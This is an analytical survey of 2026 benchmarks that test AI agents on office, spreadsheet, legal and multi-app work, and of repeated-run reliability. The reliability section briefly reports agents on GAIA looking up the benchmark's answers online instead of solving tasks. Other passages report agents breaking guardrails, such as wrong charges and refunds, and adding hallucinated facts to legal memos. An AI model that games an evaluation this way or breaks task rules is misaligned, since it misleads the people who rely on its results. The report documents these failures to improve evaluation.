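The human score is surprisingly low. An expert had approved every human file, and Zhou and colleagues used the best of at least two for each task, yet 29% of these files scored zero. Either the expert missed serious faults or the program grades more strictly than the people who would receive the files. The absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret, but comparing people with models is still useful because the same program graded both. The best model scored about two-thirds as high as junior office workers.

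People outperformed the models in most subject areas. Several models did best at extracting information and annotating documents, and came close to people on some Excel work. Slides and requests to make something look better were harder for them. This fits the OfficeEval results in one respect, since code can set a cell's value exactly but can't easily detect whether a page looks crowded.

### Spreadsheet analysis and work across several apps

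Some spreadsheet tasks are questions whose answer is a single correct number. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test of 80 such questions, launched in August. The two public examples use California's spending reports for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The agent receives one archive of spreadsheets for 1997 to 2001 and another for 2024.

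Each model tries every question five times, and a question counts as solved only if all five answers are right. The customer-service test τ-bench also uses this standard. Claude Opus 5 led at launch with 54%, and Kimi K3 scored 39%. MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 20%, but MiMo cost $0.05 per task and Sonnet cost $1.34.

The most common fault, found in 57% of the failures that Artificial Analysis classified, was settling on a wrong source or interpretation early and sticking with it. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't catch this, because a model can calculate correctly with figures from the wrong table.

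The order had changed by mid-November. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, Gemini 3.7 Flash then led with 60%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 57.5%. Inkling 2 Small had the highest average over single attempts, at 71%. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Inkling 2 Small are both lower-tier models, so a maker's most capable model was no longer the obvious choice for this kind of work.

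Other chores require changes in several programs. In a typical task from *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), an agent might have to follow a policy document while updating a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging app. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells software for connecting such apps. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, AutomationBench-AA, on 657 private tasks in 40 simulated apps.

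When the task ends, a program checks the data left in each app. Some checks are objectives, which the agent has to achieve. Others are guardrails, which are satisfied at the start and which the agent must not break, such as keeping an unrelated customer's record unchanged. The score is the share of objectives completed without breaking any guardrail.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports July results in which Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6%, though it handed about 18% of the tasks to Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 42.6% at 49 cents per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 42.1% at $1.32. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 27.8%. The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4, cost less than five cents per task. It is also open-weight, so it must have scored no higher than 27.8%.

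By late November, Gemini 4 Neon led Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with a score of 79.3%. It completed 94% of the objectives when rule violations were ignored, so it lost more points for breaking rules than for leaving work unfinished.

Some small models, including Gemma 3 12B, broke no guardrails, probably because they changed very little. A model can similarly avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

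### When extra instructions break a working task

Companies often give an agent written instructions, called skills, for recurring chores. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) tested whether skills also do harm, using 94 questions about US Treasury reports and 392 spreadsheet edits taken from Excel forums. Three agents did every task once without skills and once with each of three sets of skills, for 5,832 runs in total.

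The design compares an agent's results on the same task with and without skills, counting a gain if it passes only with them and a regression if it passes only without them. Tank and Nama counted 553 gains and 324 regressions. In one comparison, a set of skills led to 45 gains and 41 regressions on spreadsheet tasks, so the pass rate rose by only one point although about a fifth of the results changed.

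Each condition ran only once per task, so some of these changes would have happened by chance. An agent that solves a task 70% of the time will pass one run and fail the next 21% of the time, even with identical instructions. The skills therefore can't have caused all 324 regressions. But chance should produce about as many gains as regressions, and there were 229 more gains, which suggests that the skills helped overall. After correction for multiple comparisons, only three of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable improvement, all for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, where its pass rate rose from 70% to 81% or 82%.

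Individual cases give better evidence of harm. One question asked for the difference between public-works spending in 1934 and 1946. Without skills, an agent read the figures as 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With skills, it followed their instructions to the wrong 1934 figure, 949, and answered 542, although its subtraction was correct.

A skill can apparently affect an agent that never opens it, because the skill's short description is always part of the model's input. Sonnet 4.6 answered a question about customs duties correctly without skills, but gave the same wrong answer with each of the three skill sets, even though it opened none of the skills. Tank and Nama link the change to the words "revised" and "customs" in two descriptions. Three identical errors are unlikely to be noise, but the explanation is inferred from a single case.

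Anyone who adds instructions to an agent should therefore rerun the tasks it already did well, several times each, as well as the ones it used to fail.

### Partial credit and finished tasks

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, tests whether agents can operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Zhou and colleagues report that its 108 tasks require hundreds of agent steps and that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. A grader awards credit at many weighted checkpoints, so the average credit can differ greatly from the share of tasks completed in full.

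If a task has 30 equal checkpoints and an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each one, the agent's average credit is 95%, but it passes all 30 only 21% of the time. Another agent might finish 21% of its tasks perfectly and make no progress on the rest, for an average credit of 21%. The two are equally reliable for someone who wants to leave the agent unattended, but the first is much better for someone who plans to correct the results, because it leaves an average of only 1.5 faults per task.

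How an agent controls the computer also affects its score. Zhou and colleagues ran Kimi K2.6 with screen control only, with code only, and with both. On office tasks from the original OSWorld, having both worked best and code alone worked worst. On OmegaUse-OfficeVal, code alone scored 14.4, both together scored 13.8 and screen control alone scored 0.8. A model that scores poorly when it clicks through menus may therefore score much higher when it can edit the file with code.

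### Which chores depend on the model's tier

The table gives scores from each test's first publication. The last column shows the cheapest model with a published cost and score, or the lowest-scoring model where no costs are available. The tests use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | What the score measures | Best | Middle | Cheapest or lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
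| EmailBench, September 2026 | Requests passed | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.5% | GPT-5.4, 25.7% | GPT-5, 20.9% |
| OfficeEval, June 2026, one program | Points earned | Claude Opus 4.7, 36.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.3% | Grok-4.1-fast, 2.8% |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal, July 2026 | Points after penalties | GLM-5.2, 17.9 | Kimi K2.6, 17.0 | Qwen3.7-Plus, 17.5 ($0.22) |
| AA-AnalystAgent, August 2026 | Questions right five times out of five | Claude Opus 5, 54% | Kimi K3, 39% | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 20% ($0.05) |
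| AutomationBench-AA, July 2026 | Objectives met without breaking rules | Claude Fable 5, 48.6% | GPT-5.5, 42.1% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 42.6% ($0.49) |

The evidence for cheaper models is strongest on small spreadsheet edits. In the experiment on skills, the original grader couldn't calculate some modern Excel formulas and marked correct answers as wrong. When Tank and Nama regraded the runs that used skills, the average pass rate rose from 67% to 78% for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and from 81% to 85% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grading errors had caused about half of the apparent gap between them, but GPT-5.4-mini still failed about one edit in five.

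The same two models were much further apart on questions about Treasury reports. With skills, GPT-5.4-mini answered 57% correctly and Sonnet 4.6 answered 79%. These questions are hard because the model must find the right table and definition in long documents, a task similar to the research tasks in the FACTS tests, where higher-tier models did better. But the two models ran in different harnesses, so not all of the gap is due to tier.

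Lower-tier models can cost more to run than higher-tier ones. In August, Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.79 per question on AA-AnalystAgent, while the higher-tier Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.80. On AutomationBench-AA, however, Flash matched GPT-5.5 at just over a third of the cost.

Finance work came closest to being too hard for every tier. In July, agents on AutomationBench-AA completed about a third of the finance objectives on average, compared with around 60% in support and operations. The leading overall score has since risen by about 30 points, so finance may no longer be so difficult. Most models tested on EmailBench's calendar requests failed them, but the test included no small or current frontier models and its calendar software had faults, so the results can't show that every tier would fail.

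## Large office deliverables built from many files

Some office deliverables, such as financial models, board presentations and legal reports, draw on hundreds of emails, spreadsheets and meeting notes. An agent has to find what matters in those files, handle conflicts between them, and produce something colleagues can use. It can meet most of the requirements for such work and still hardly ever produce a deliverable that meets all of them.

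### AA-Briefcase

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test, launched in June, of 91 private tasks from four simulated projects in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Each project lasts several weeks, with up to five tasks a week. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months developing them. The projects have nearly 2,000 source files in total, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 messages from Slack, a workplace chat program. Some of the files contradict each other.

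The agent works without internet access and has up to 500 turns to finish a task. Language models then mark each check on a rubric as passed or failed. One check, for example, is whether the agent met a requirement that appears in only one source file. The language models also compare the deliverable with another model's, once for the quality of the analysis and once for how professional it looks.

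Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate at launch, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

The rubric isn't designed to measure hallucination. Artificial Analysis gives the rubric grader the instructions and the deliverable but not the source files, so an invented figure lowers the agent's score only if one of the checks covers it.

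The test is easier than a real project in one respect, because agents do each task separately and later tasks may come with standard versions of the earlier work, so an agent never has to build on its own mistakes in earlier tasks. But the agent also can't ask anyone a question, which makes the test harder. If it finds two different revenue figures, it has to choose between them, whereas an employee would probably ask a colleague which one to use.

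### More source files, and quieter failures

For each check, Artificial Analysis identified the smallest set of files a model must read to pass. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files, and weaker models' pass rates fell further.

The strongest models therefore failed about 45% of the checks even when they had no source file to find. Needing more files raised the failure rate, but it wasn't the main reason they failed. If each file had the same independent risk of being missed or misread, a drop in the pass rate from 55% to 40% over five files would mean a risk of about 6% per file. The real figure may be lower, because checks that need five files are probably harder in other ways too.

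The model tiers in this analysis are based on score, not price. Models in the top tier passed at least 30% of all rubric checks, those in the middle tier passed 15% to 30%, and those in the bottom tier passed less than 15%. The top tier has the highest pass rates by definition, so the only finding about tiers here is that their pass rates fall at different speeds.

The types of failure also differed by tier. Weaker models most often failed to carry out the task at all. They missed relevant files, submitted unusable deliverables or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often left some requirements unmet, including some from the original request and some scattered across the source files. Incorrect or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common in every tier.

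These are shares of each tier's own failures. Unmet requirements can make up a larger share for strong models because those models fail less often in other ways, so a larger share doesn't mean that they overlook more requirements than weak models do.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the stronger models' failures as harder to notice, much like those of frontier models in Laban and colleagues' editing test. The stronger models make fewer errors, but each one may take longer to find. For example, if a presentation ignores a limit mentioned in one Slack message, a manager will notice only by remembering the message or reading the thread.

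### What a higher price buys

At launch, the average cost of an AA-Briefcase task varied about 800-fold across models, from roughly $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5. The cheapest models all scored well below the best ones, but cost and quality were only loosely related. For example, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored about 90 points below Claude Opus 4.8 but cost less than a quarter as much.

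Those points are Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. On the usual Elo scale, if one model's rating is d points above another's, its chance of winning a comparison is

probability of winning = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 90 points, which means it would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis combines three ratings, for rubric results, analysis and presentation. It calculates the rubric rating by treating two models' results on a task as a match. The combined rating therefore ranks the models but doesn't measure how many deliverables were good enough to use.

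More output didn't reliably mean better work either. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the most, averaging 146,000 tokens per task, but scored about 720 points lower than Fable 5, which wrote slightly less.

The ratings changed a great deal over the following months, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale in September, so the June and November ratings can't be compared. In early November 2026, two Anthropic models led *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, each listed at several levels of reasoning effort.

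| Reasoning effort | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1634 | 1682 |
| Extra high | 1742 | 1760 |
| Maximum | 1813 | 1800 |

At maximum effort, Sonnet's confidence interval runs from 1802 to 1825 and Opus's from 1789 to 1812. The intervals overlap, and a 13-point lead would mean winning only about 52% of comparisons, so there is no good evidence that either model is better. Opus is more expensive, costing $17.93 per task at maximum effort on the legal benchmark below, compared with $14.03 for Sonnet.

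Opus, the higher tier, had an advantage at lower effort. At the high setting it led by 48 points, and the intervals were well apart. Customers who limit reasoning to save time or money may therefore get more from Opus, but those who always use the maximum setting have little reason to pay for it. Claude Fable 5.1, which is even more expensive, was rated 1669 at maximum effort, below both other models.

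The ranking of models also depends on the test. *APEX-Agents* covers long tasks in professional services that involve several applications, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version with 452 tasks, the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*. Qwen4 Max led that version in late November with 59.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was second with 47.1%, although it did poorly on AA-Briefcase. Neither ranking alone is enough for choosing a model for large deliverables.

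### Financial workbooks at graded difficulty

AA-Briefcase measures difficulty by the number of files, but for financial workbooks the number of linked calculations matters more. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on tasks from two financial modelling competitions and a training course. In one task, the agent receives a PDF about the acquisition of a fictional company. It must build a workbook that links the company's profit and loss statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, then calculate the buyer's rate of return over ten years.

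The reference solutions have a median of about 2,600 cells and 933 function calls. In SpreadsheetBench, a widely used test of smaller spreadsheet edits, the medians are about 100 cells and 10 function calls.

Yen and colleagues rated each task from 1 to 6 on scope, modelling, financial knowledge and Excel skill, then calculated

difficulty = (scope + modelling)/3 + (finance + Excel)/6

and rounded the result. A task rated 4 for scope, 4 for modelling, 2 for finance and 5 for Excel comes to 3.8, which makes it level 4. People can generally do level 2 tasks without deep financial expertise, while recent graduates need help from experienced modellers at level 4.

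A language model graded every workbook for accuracy, formulas and format, and human experts agreed with 92% of the verdicts they checked. The best score was 92.4 out of 100 at level 2, by Claude Code, and 72.6 at level 4, by Codex. The best agents lost more than three times as many points on the harder tasks. Claude Code's own score fell by at least 19.8 points, since 72.6 was the highest score at level 4.

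Each of these scores is a weighted average over many criteria, not the share of workbooks that were correct, and Yen and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are subjective. A workbook can score above 90 and still give the wrong rate of return. There were few level 5 tasks and none at level 6, so the results provide little evidence about the hardest financial work.

Most agents spent longer on harder tasks. Qwen, Kimi and ChatGPT Agent took about the same time at every difficulty level and scored worse than similar agents. They may have failed to identify which tasks were hard, or stopped working on the parts they couldn't do.

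#### Correct numbers in an unusable workbook

Some agents did the calculations outside the spreadsheet and pasted in the answers. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web version filled the output columns with correct numbers but no formulas. Yen and colleagues found that ChatGPT Pro and the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT did this more often.

Pasting a number where a formula belongs is a serious fault in a financial model because managers use the model to test different assumptions. If somebody changes expected growth from 3% to 5%, a pasted forecast doesn't update, so the workbook shows a forecast based on 3% growth next to an assumption of 5%. The pasted number is an error but not a hallucination, because nothing in the file was false when the agent delivered it.

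Checking the final figure can also miss faulty formulas. In another task, Claude's web version had to add up the previous four quarters but used a range that was off by one. The quarterly figures were so similar that the answer still came out as expected. The same formula could easily give a wrong answer with next year's figures.

### The same model in a different harness

Yen and colleagues ran the same models in different harnesses, so the effect of the model can be separated from that of the software around it. Claude Fable 5, for example, ran in Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Claude Code and in a harness the researchers built. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in their makers' harnesses than in the researchers' harness.

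The leading models scored about the same inside the researchers' harness, so much of the difference between leading products may come from the harness. OfficeEval also suggested this, because two models with equal scores on single programs got very different scores as agents. Yen and colleagues couldn't inspect the commercial harnesses, so they don't know which features help. A company may also train its model to use its own harness, in which case another company couldn't get the same benefit by copying the software.

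A harness designed for a particular program doesn't always produce better files than a general-purpose one. The Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT produced worse spreadsheets than Claude's ordinary web version, with more inconsistent font colours and missing unit labels.

Harness features also help only if the model uses them. On AA-Briefcase, models that accept images could look at their finished pages before submitting them. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 did so 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 12 times, and these two had the best presentation ratings. GPT-5.4 Mini looked twice per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about once every ten tasks. Looking at the page probably helps, since it is the easiest way to notice overlapping text, but the two leaders are also stronger models in general.

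Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase and its other tests of office deliverables in one harness, Stirrup, which makes the comparison between models fairer. But a model may do better in its maker's own product than the published scores suggest, as happened on MBABench.

### GDPval and comparisons with professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations, with tasks supplied by people who have long experience in them. Its main result is based on comparisons instead of a rubric. Graders see a model's deliverable next to a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

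Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI's GDPval Isn't Just a Test, It's a Tool for Navigation* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at launch, winning or tying on 47.6% of tasks. In later results, the best model won or tied on roughly 74%.

The 47.6% win rate compares the model's work with a professional's, so it can't be converted into an error rate of 52.4%. If graders picked between the two at random, the model would win half the time, whether both did flawless work on every task or both made a serious mistake on every task. A 50% win rate is therefore compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%.

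A model's deliverable can lose to a professional's even if it has no errors, because the professional's may be clearer or more thorough. A 74% rate of wins and ties also doesn't mean that an employer could use 74% of the model's deliverables unchecked, since some of them may have beaten a poor human one.

File format made a large difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of the time with PDFs, 45% with Excel files and 48% with PowerPoint files, but only 14% with plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. This is surprising, since language models produce plain text most easily. Graders may give models credit for good layout, which plain text doesn't have, or the plain-text tasks may have been harder for models.

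#### Later versions without the professional

Artificial Analysis adapted GDPval into a contest between models, called GDPval-AA. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* describes the first version, in which Gemini 3 Pro compared two models' answers to the same prompt. GPT-5.2 led with an Elo rating of 1428, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399.

The second version of GDPval-AA uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, that version used human professional work to set the rating scale, which gave readers a rough way to compare models with people. Version 2.1 instead sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Artificial Analysis now picks the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models to reduce the influence of any one judge's preferences.

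Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in late November 2026 with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The three are effectively tied, since their confidence intervals are about ±26 points. On the usual Elo scale, Claude Opus 5.5's rating means it would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The ratings don't show how either model compares with a professional.

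A comparison can miss mistakes that matter to the person using the file. In one task, the agent must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band of five, with icons for the amplifiers and microphones, a numbered list of inputs and outputs, and the monitor speakers numbered counterclockwise from stage right. A judge may well prefer an attractive plan with two speakers numbered wrongly to an ugly one without mistakes, even though a sound engineer at the venue would want the accurate plan.

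### Legal work with no credit for material hallucinations

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, grades deliverables much more strictly in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). A task counts as complete only if the deliverable passes every criterion. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) explains that a memo finding eight of a deal's ten serious risks isn't 80% useful, because either of the missing two could ruin the deal. One sample task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents.

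Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. In the first results, from July, Claude Fable 5 passed 93.6% of the individual criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 of the 28 models completed none (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026).

In version 1.1, a deliverable also gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on an important point. Minor hallucinations don't affect the score. Artificial Analysis has one model list the statements that seem false or unsupported by the task's documents. A second model then reviews each statement and can dismiss it.

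The check covers only claims about the documents and the facts of the matter, not citations to court cases and statutes, so a memo could cite a case that doesn't exist and still pass. Invented cases are among the errors that lawyers most need to catch, and HalluHard showed that they are common when models work without web search, as they do here.

The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* in early November 2026. They aren't comparable with the July results, because the tasks, criteria and judges have changed.

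| Model | Tasks completed | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 | $13.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 90.0% | 0.59 | $17.93 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.9% | 94.8% | 3.82 | $10.23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.3% | 86.0% | 0.38 | $0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.8% | 92.1% | 1.03 | $14.03 |
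| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8% | 88.0% | 1.61 | $0.43 |

Three judges grade every criterion, and the completion score is the share of judges who passed the whole deliverable, averaged across tasks. Muse Wonder Full's score of 13.1% is equivalent to passing about 16 of the 120 tasks.

Long rubrics make a perfect result unlikely, as with the checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0. The median rubric has 55 criteria, and a model with an independent 95.5% chance of passing each one would pass them all 8% of the time.

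GPT-6 Astra passed 90.6% of criteria and should have completed well under 1% of tasks by this calculation, but it completed 8.6%. Its missed criteria must be concentrated in certain tasks. Failed runs may explain some of this concentration, because a run that reaches the turn limit or submits an unreadable file fails every criterion.

Gemini 4 Argon passed more criteria than Astra but had nearly four material hallucinations per task, compared with about one in every 33 tasks for Astra. If Argon's hallucinations were scattered at random across tasks, only about 2% of its deliverables would be free of them. A lawyer would mainly need to check Argon's drafts for false statements and Astra's for missing points.

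Astra's advantage may partly reflect the choice of hallucination checker. The checker is GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and the four OpenAI models among the top 15 have the four lowest hallucination rates. OpenAI's models may be more careful, which would fit the company's research emphasis on abstention, but the checker could also miss the kinds of mistake that related models make. Artificial Analysis tested its panel of rubric judges for favouritism towards their own model families and found very little, but that panel is separate from the hallucination checker.

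The completion scores are weak evidence about the value of a higher tier. With 120 tasks, a score near 10% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the gap between Astra and Luna could be partly due to chance. Sonnet and Haiku have the same score, although Sonnet costs 33 times as much.

The number of faults per deliverable is more useful to someone who plans to correct the draft. On a rubric of 55 criteria, Astra would miss about five and Luna about eight. Among three of Anthropic's models, material hallucinations fall from 1.61 per task for Haiku to 1.03 for Sonnet and 0.59 for Opus. Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception, with 1.32 hallucinations per task at a cost of $21.73 per task. Higher-tier models often leave fewer mistakes to correct, but a lawyer would still have to review nearly every document.

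## Repeated runs and stated confidence

A benchmark score is usually an average, so it doesn't show whether a model would succeed at the same task again. A model that completes 80% of its tasks may fail the same 20% every time, or it may fail each task 20% of the time. People who rely on its work need to know which is true, and whether its stated confidence helps predict mistakes.

### Two models with the same average

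Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks five times. Model A always solves the same eight and never solves the other two. Model B has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each attempt.

One way to tell them apart is pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If the model's chance on a single attempt is p, then pass^k for that task is p^k, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A similar measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the k attempts succeeds. A third, outcome consistency, is

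outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

averaged over the tasks. It is 1 for a task that the model always or never solves and 0 for one that it solves half the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Right five times out of five (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Right at least once in five (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance that one of two runs passes and the other fails | 0% | 32% |

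Model A is easier to supervise. After a few trials, its manager knows which two tasks it can't do, gives those to someone else and doesn't check the other eight. Model B can make mistakes on any task, so the manager would have to check everything.

The exception is work that a computer can easily check, such as a program that must pass a set of tests. Model B can then retry until it succeeds, while model A will never solve its two hard tasks. Running every task twice is usually enough to tell the models apart, because B's two results would differ on about three tasks in ten.

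Real models fall somewhere between A and B. TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains* gives an old example in which an agent using GPT-4o succeeded on over 60% of the tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, when it tried each one once, but on less than 25% when it had to succeed on all eight tries. With a 60% success rate on a single try, a model like A would have stayed at 60% over eight tries and one like B would have dropped to under 2%.

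Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5 for 18 models on routine enterprise tasks. GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning effort came first with 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 36%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 33%. Even on Toloka's most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 reached about 60%, so most of its successes must come from tasks that it solves every time. Toloka, a vendor reporting its own study, describes GPT-5.5 as roughly a coin flip on this work, but a model with a 50% chance on every attempt would have a pass^5 of only 3%. GPT-5.5 is much more like model A, so a company could find out which of its own tasks are safe to delegate.

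The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. On AA-AnalystAgent, Inkling 2 Small led on single attempts, but Gemini 3.7 Flash led on the share of tasks solved in all five of five attempts.

### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied repeated runs in much more detail. They drew on engineering standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

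- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time it does a task.
- **Robustness** is whether its accuracy holds up when the instructions are worded differently, the data arrive in another format or a tool fails.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that could do.

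The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, opening files and reasoning over several steps, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent passes only if the database ends up in the correct state.

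Both benchmarks needed repairs first. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If the answer key is wrong, a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident. According to Princeton's *Provider: Google*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the cleaned set, and its predictability score rose from 0.56 to 0.78.

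On GAIA, agents could find the answers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, had already caught agents searching for a benchmark on the website Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists three leaks that the team has since closed: a file containing the correct answer, a folder name that revealed the benchmark, and copies of the answers online. The team also found that agents had consistently failed every task with an Excel file because the harness lacked a software component, not because of any fault in the models.

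Each agent did every task five times. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't have that setting, so they ran with their defaults. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user. For instance, a formal question about the population of France's capital became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls".

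After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100.

The team corrected its formula for outcome consistency after publishing a first draft. The old formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, whereas a task solved four times in five now scores 0.36, so scores from the draft can't be compared with the ones below. With only five runs, chance can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Model B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because it would pass some tasks all five times by luck.

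### What improves with a higher tier

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The table shows scores for six of the models on GAIA, taken from Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*. Every score except accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The score for reworded prompts is accuracy on the rewordings divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1.

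| Model | Right | Outcome consistency | Reworded prompts | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

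Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, two tiers of the same generation, fit the general finding well. They were equally consistent, but Pro was better calibrated and lost less accuracy to rewording. Its accuracy fell from 53% to about 43%, while Flash's fell from 47% to about 32%. The newer pair doesn't fit, since Gemini 3.5 Flash matched or slightly beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on everything in the table except discrimination, though it came out three months later.

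Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, has the same outcome consistency as Gemini 3.5 Flash because it fails nearly every task nearly every time. Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. At Haiku's 12.9% accuracy, the lowest possible score is about 0.55, even if the model has the same chance of success on every task. At GPT-5.5's accuracy, the lowest is 0.07. A high consistency score therefore means little unless accuracy is also high.

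GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 implies that if it did a GAIA task twice, it would pass once and fail once about 25% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure is about 10%. On a second attempt, GPT-5.5 would pass about a third of the tasks it had failed, and Flash would pass about a quarter.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Randomness settings may also contribute, since the reasoning models, including several of the largest in the study, couldn't run with randomness set to zero. Consistency also depends on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives that model an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA but 0.84 on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools and fewer ways to complete a task.

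Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their resource use was also unpredictable. GPT-5.5's resource consistency on GAIA was 0.61, which by the study's formula means that the standard deviation of its resource use was about half the average. If a task costs $1 on average, a bill of 50 cents or $1.50 would not be unusual.

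Nearly all the models seemed to cope well with tool failures, but few of those failures lasted. Rabanser and colleagues' software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, then retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten remains after three retries, so only about 2% of calls actually fail. The researchers find it counterintuitive that models tolerate technical failures but have trouble with rephrased requests. Part of the explanation may be that the agents saw every reworded prompt but few lasting failures.

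The clearest gain over the older small models is in safety. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives that model a compliance score of 0.36 on τ-bench, meaning it broke at least one rule in about 64% of tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 had overall safety scores of 0.99 and 0.96, compared with 0.55 for Haiku. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. GPT-4o judged the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is an imperfect judge.

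### Harder tasks

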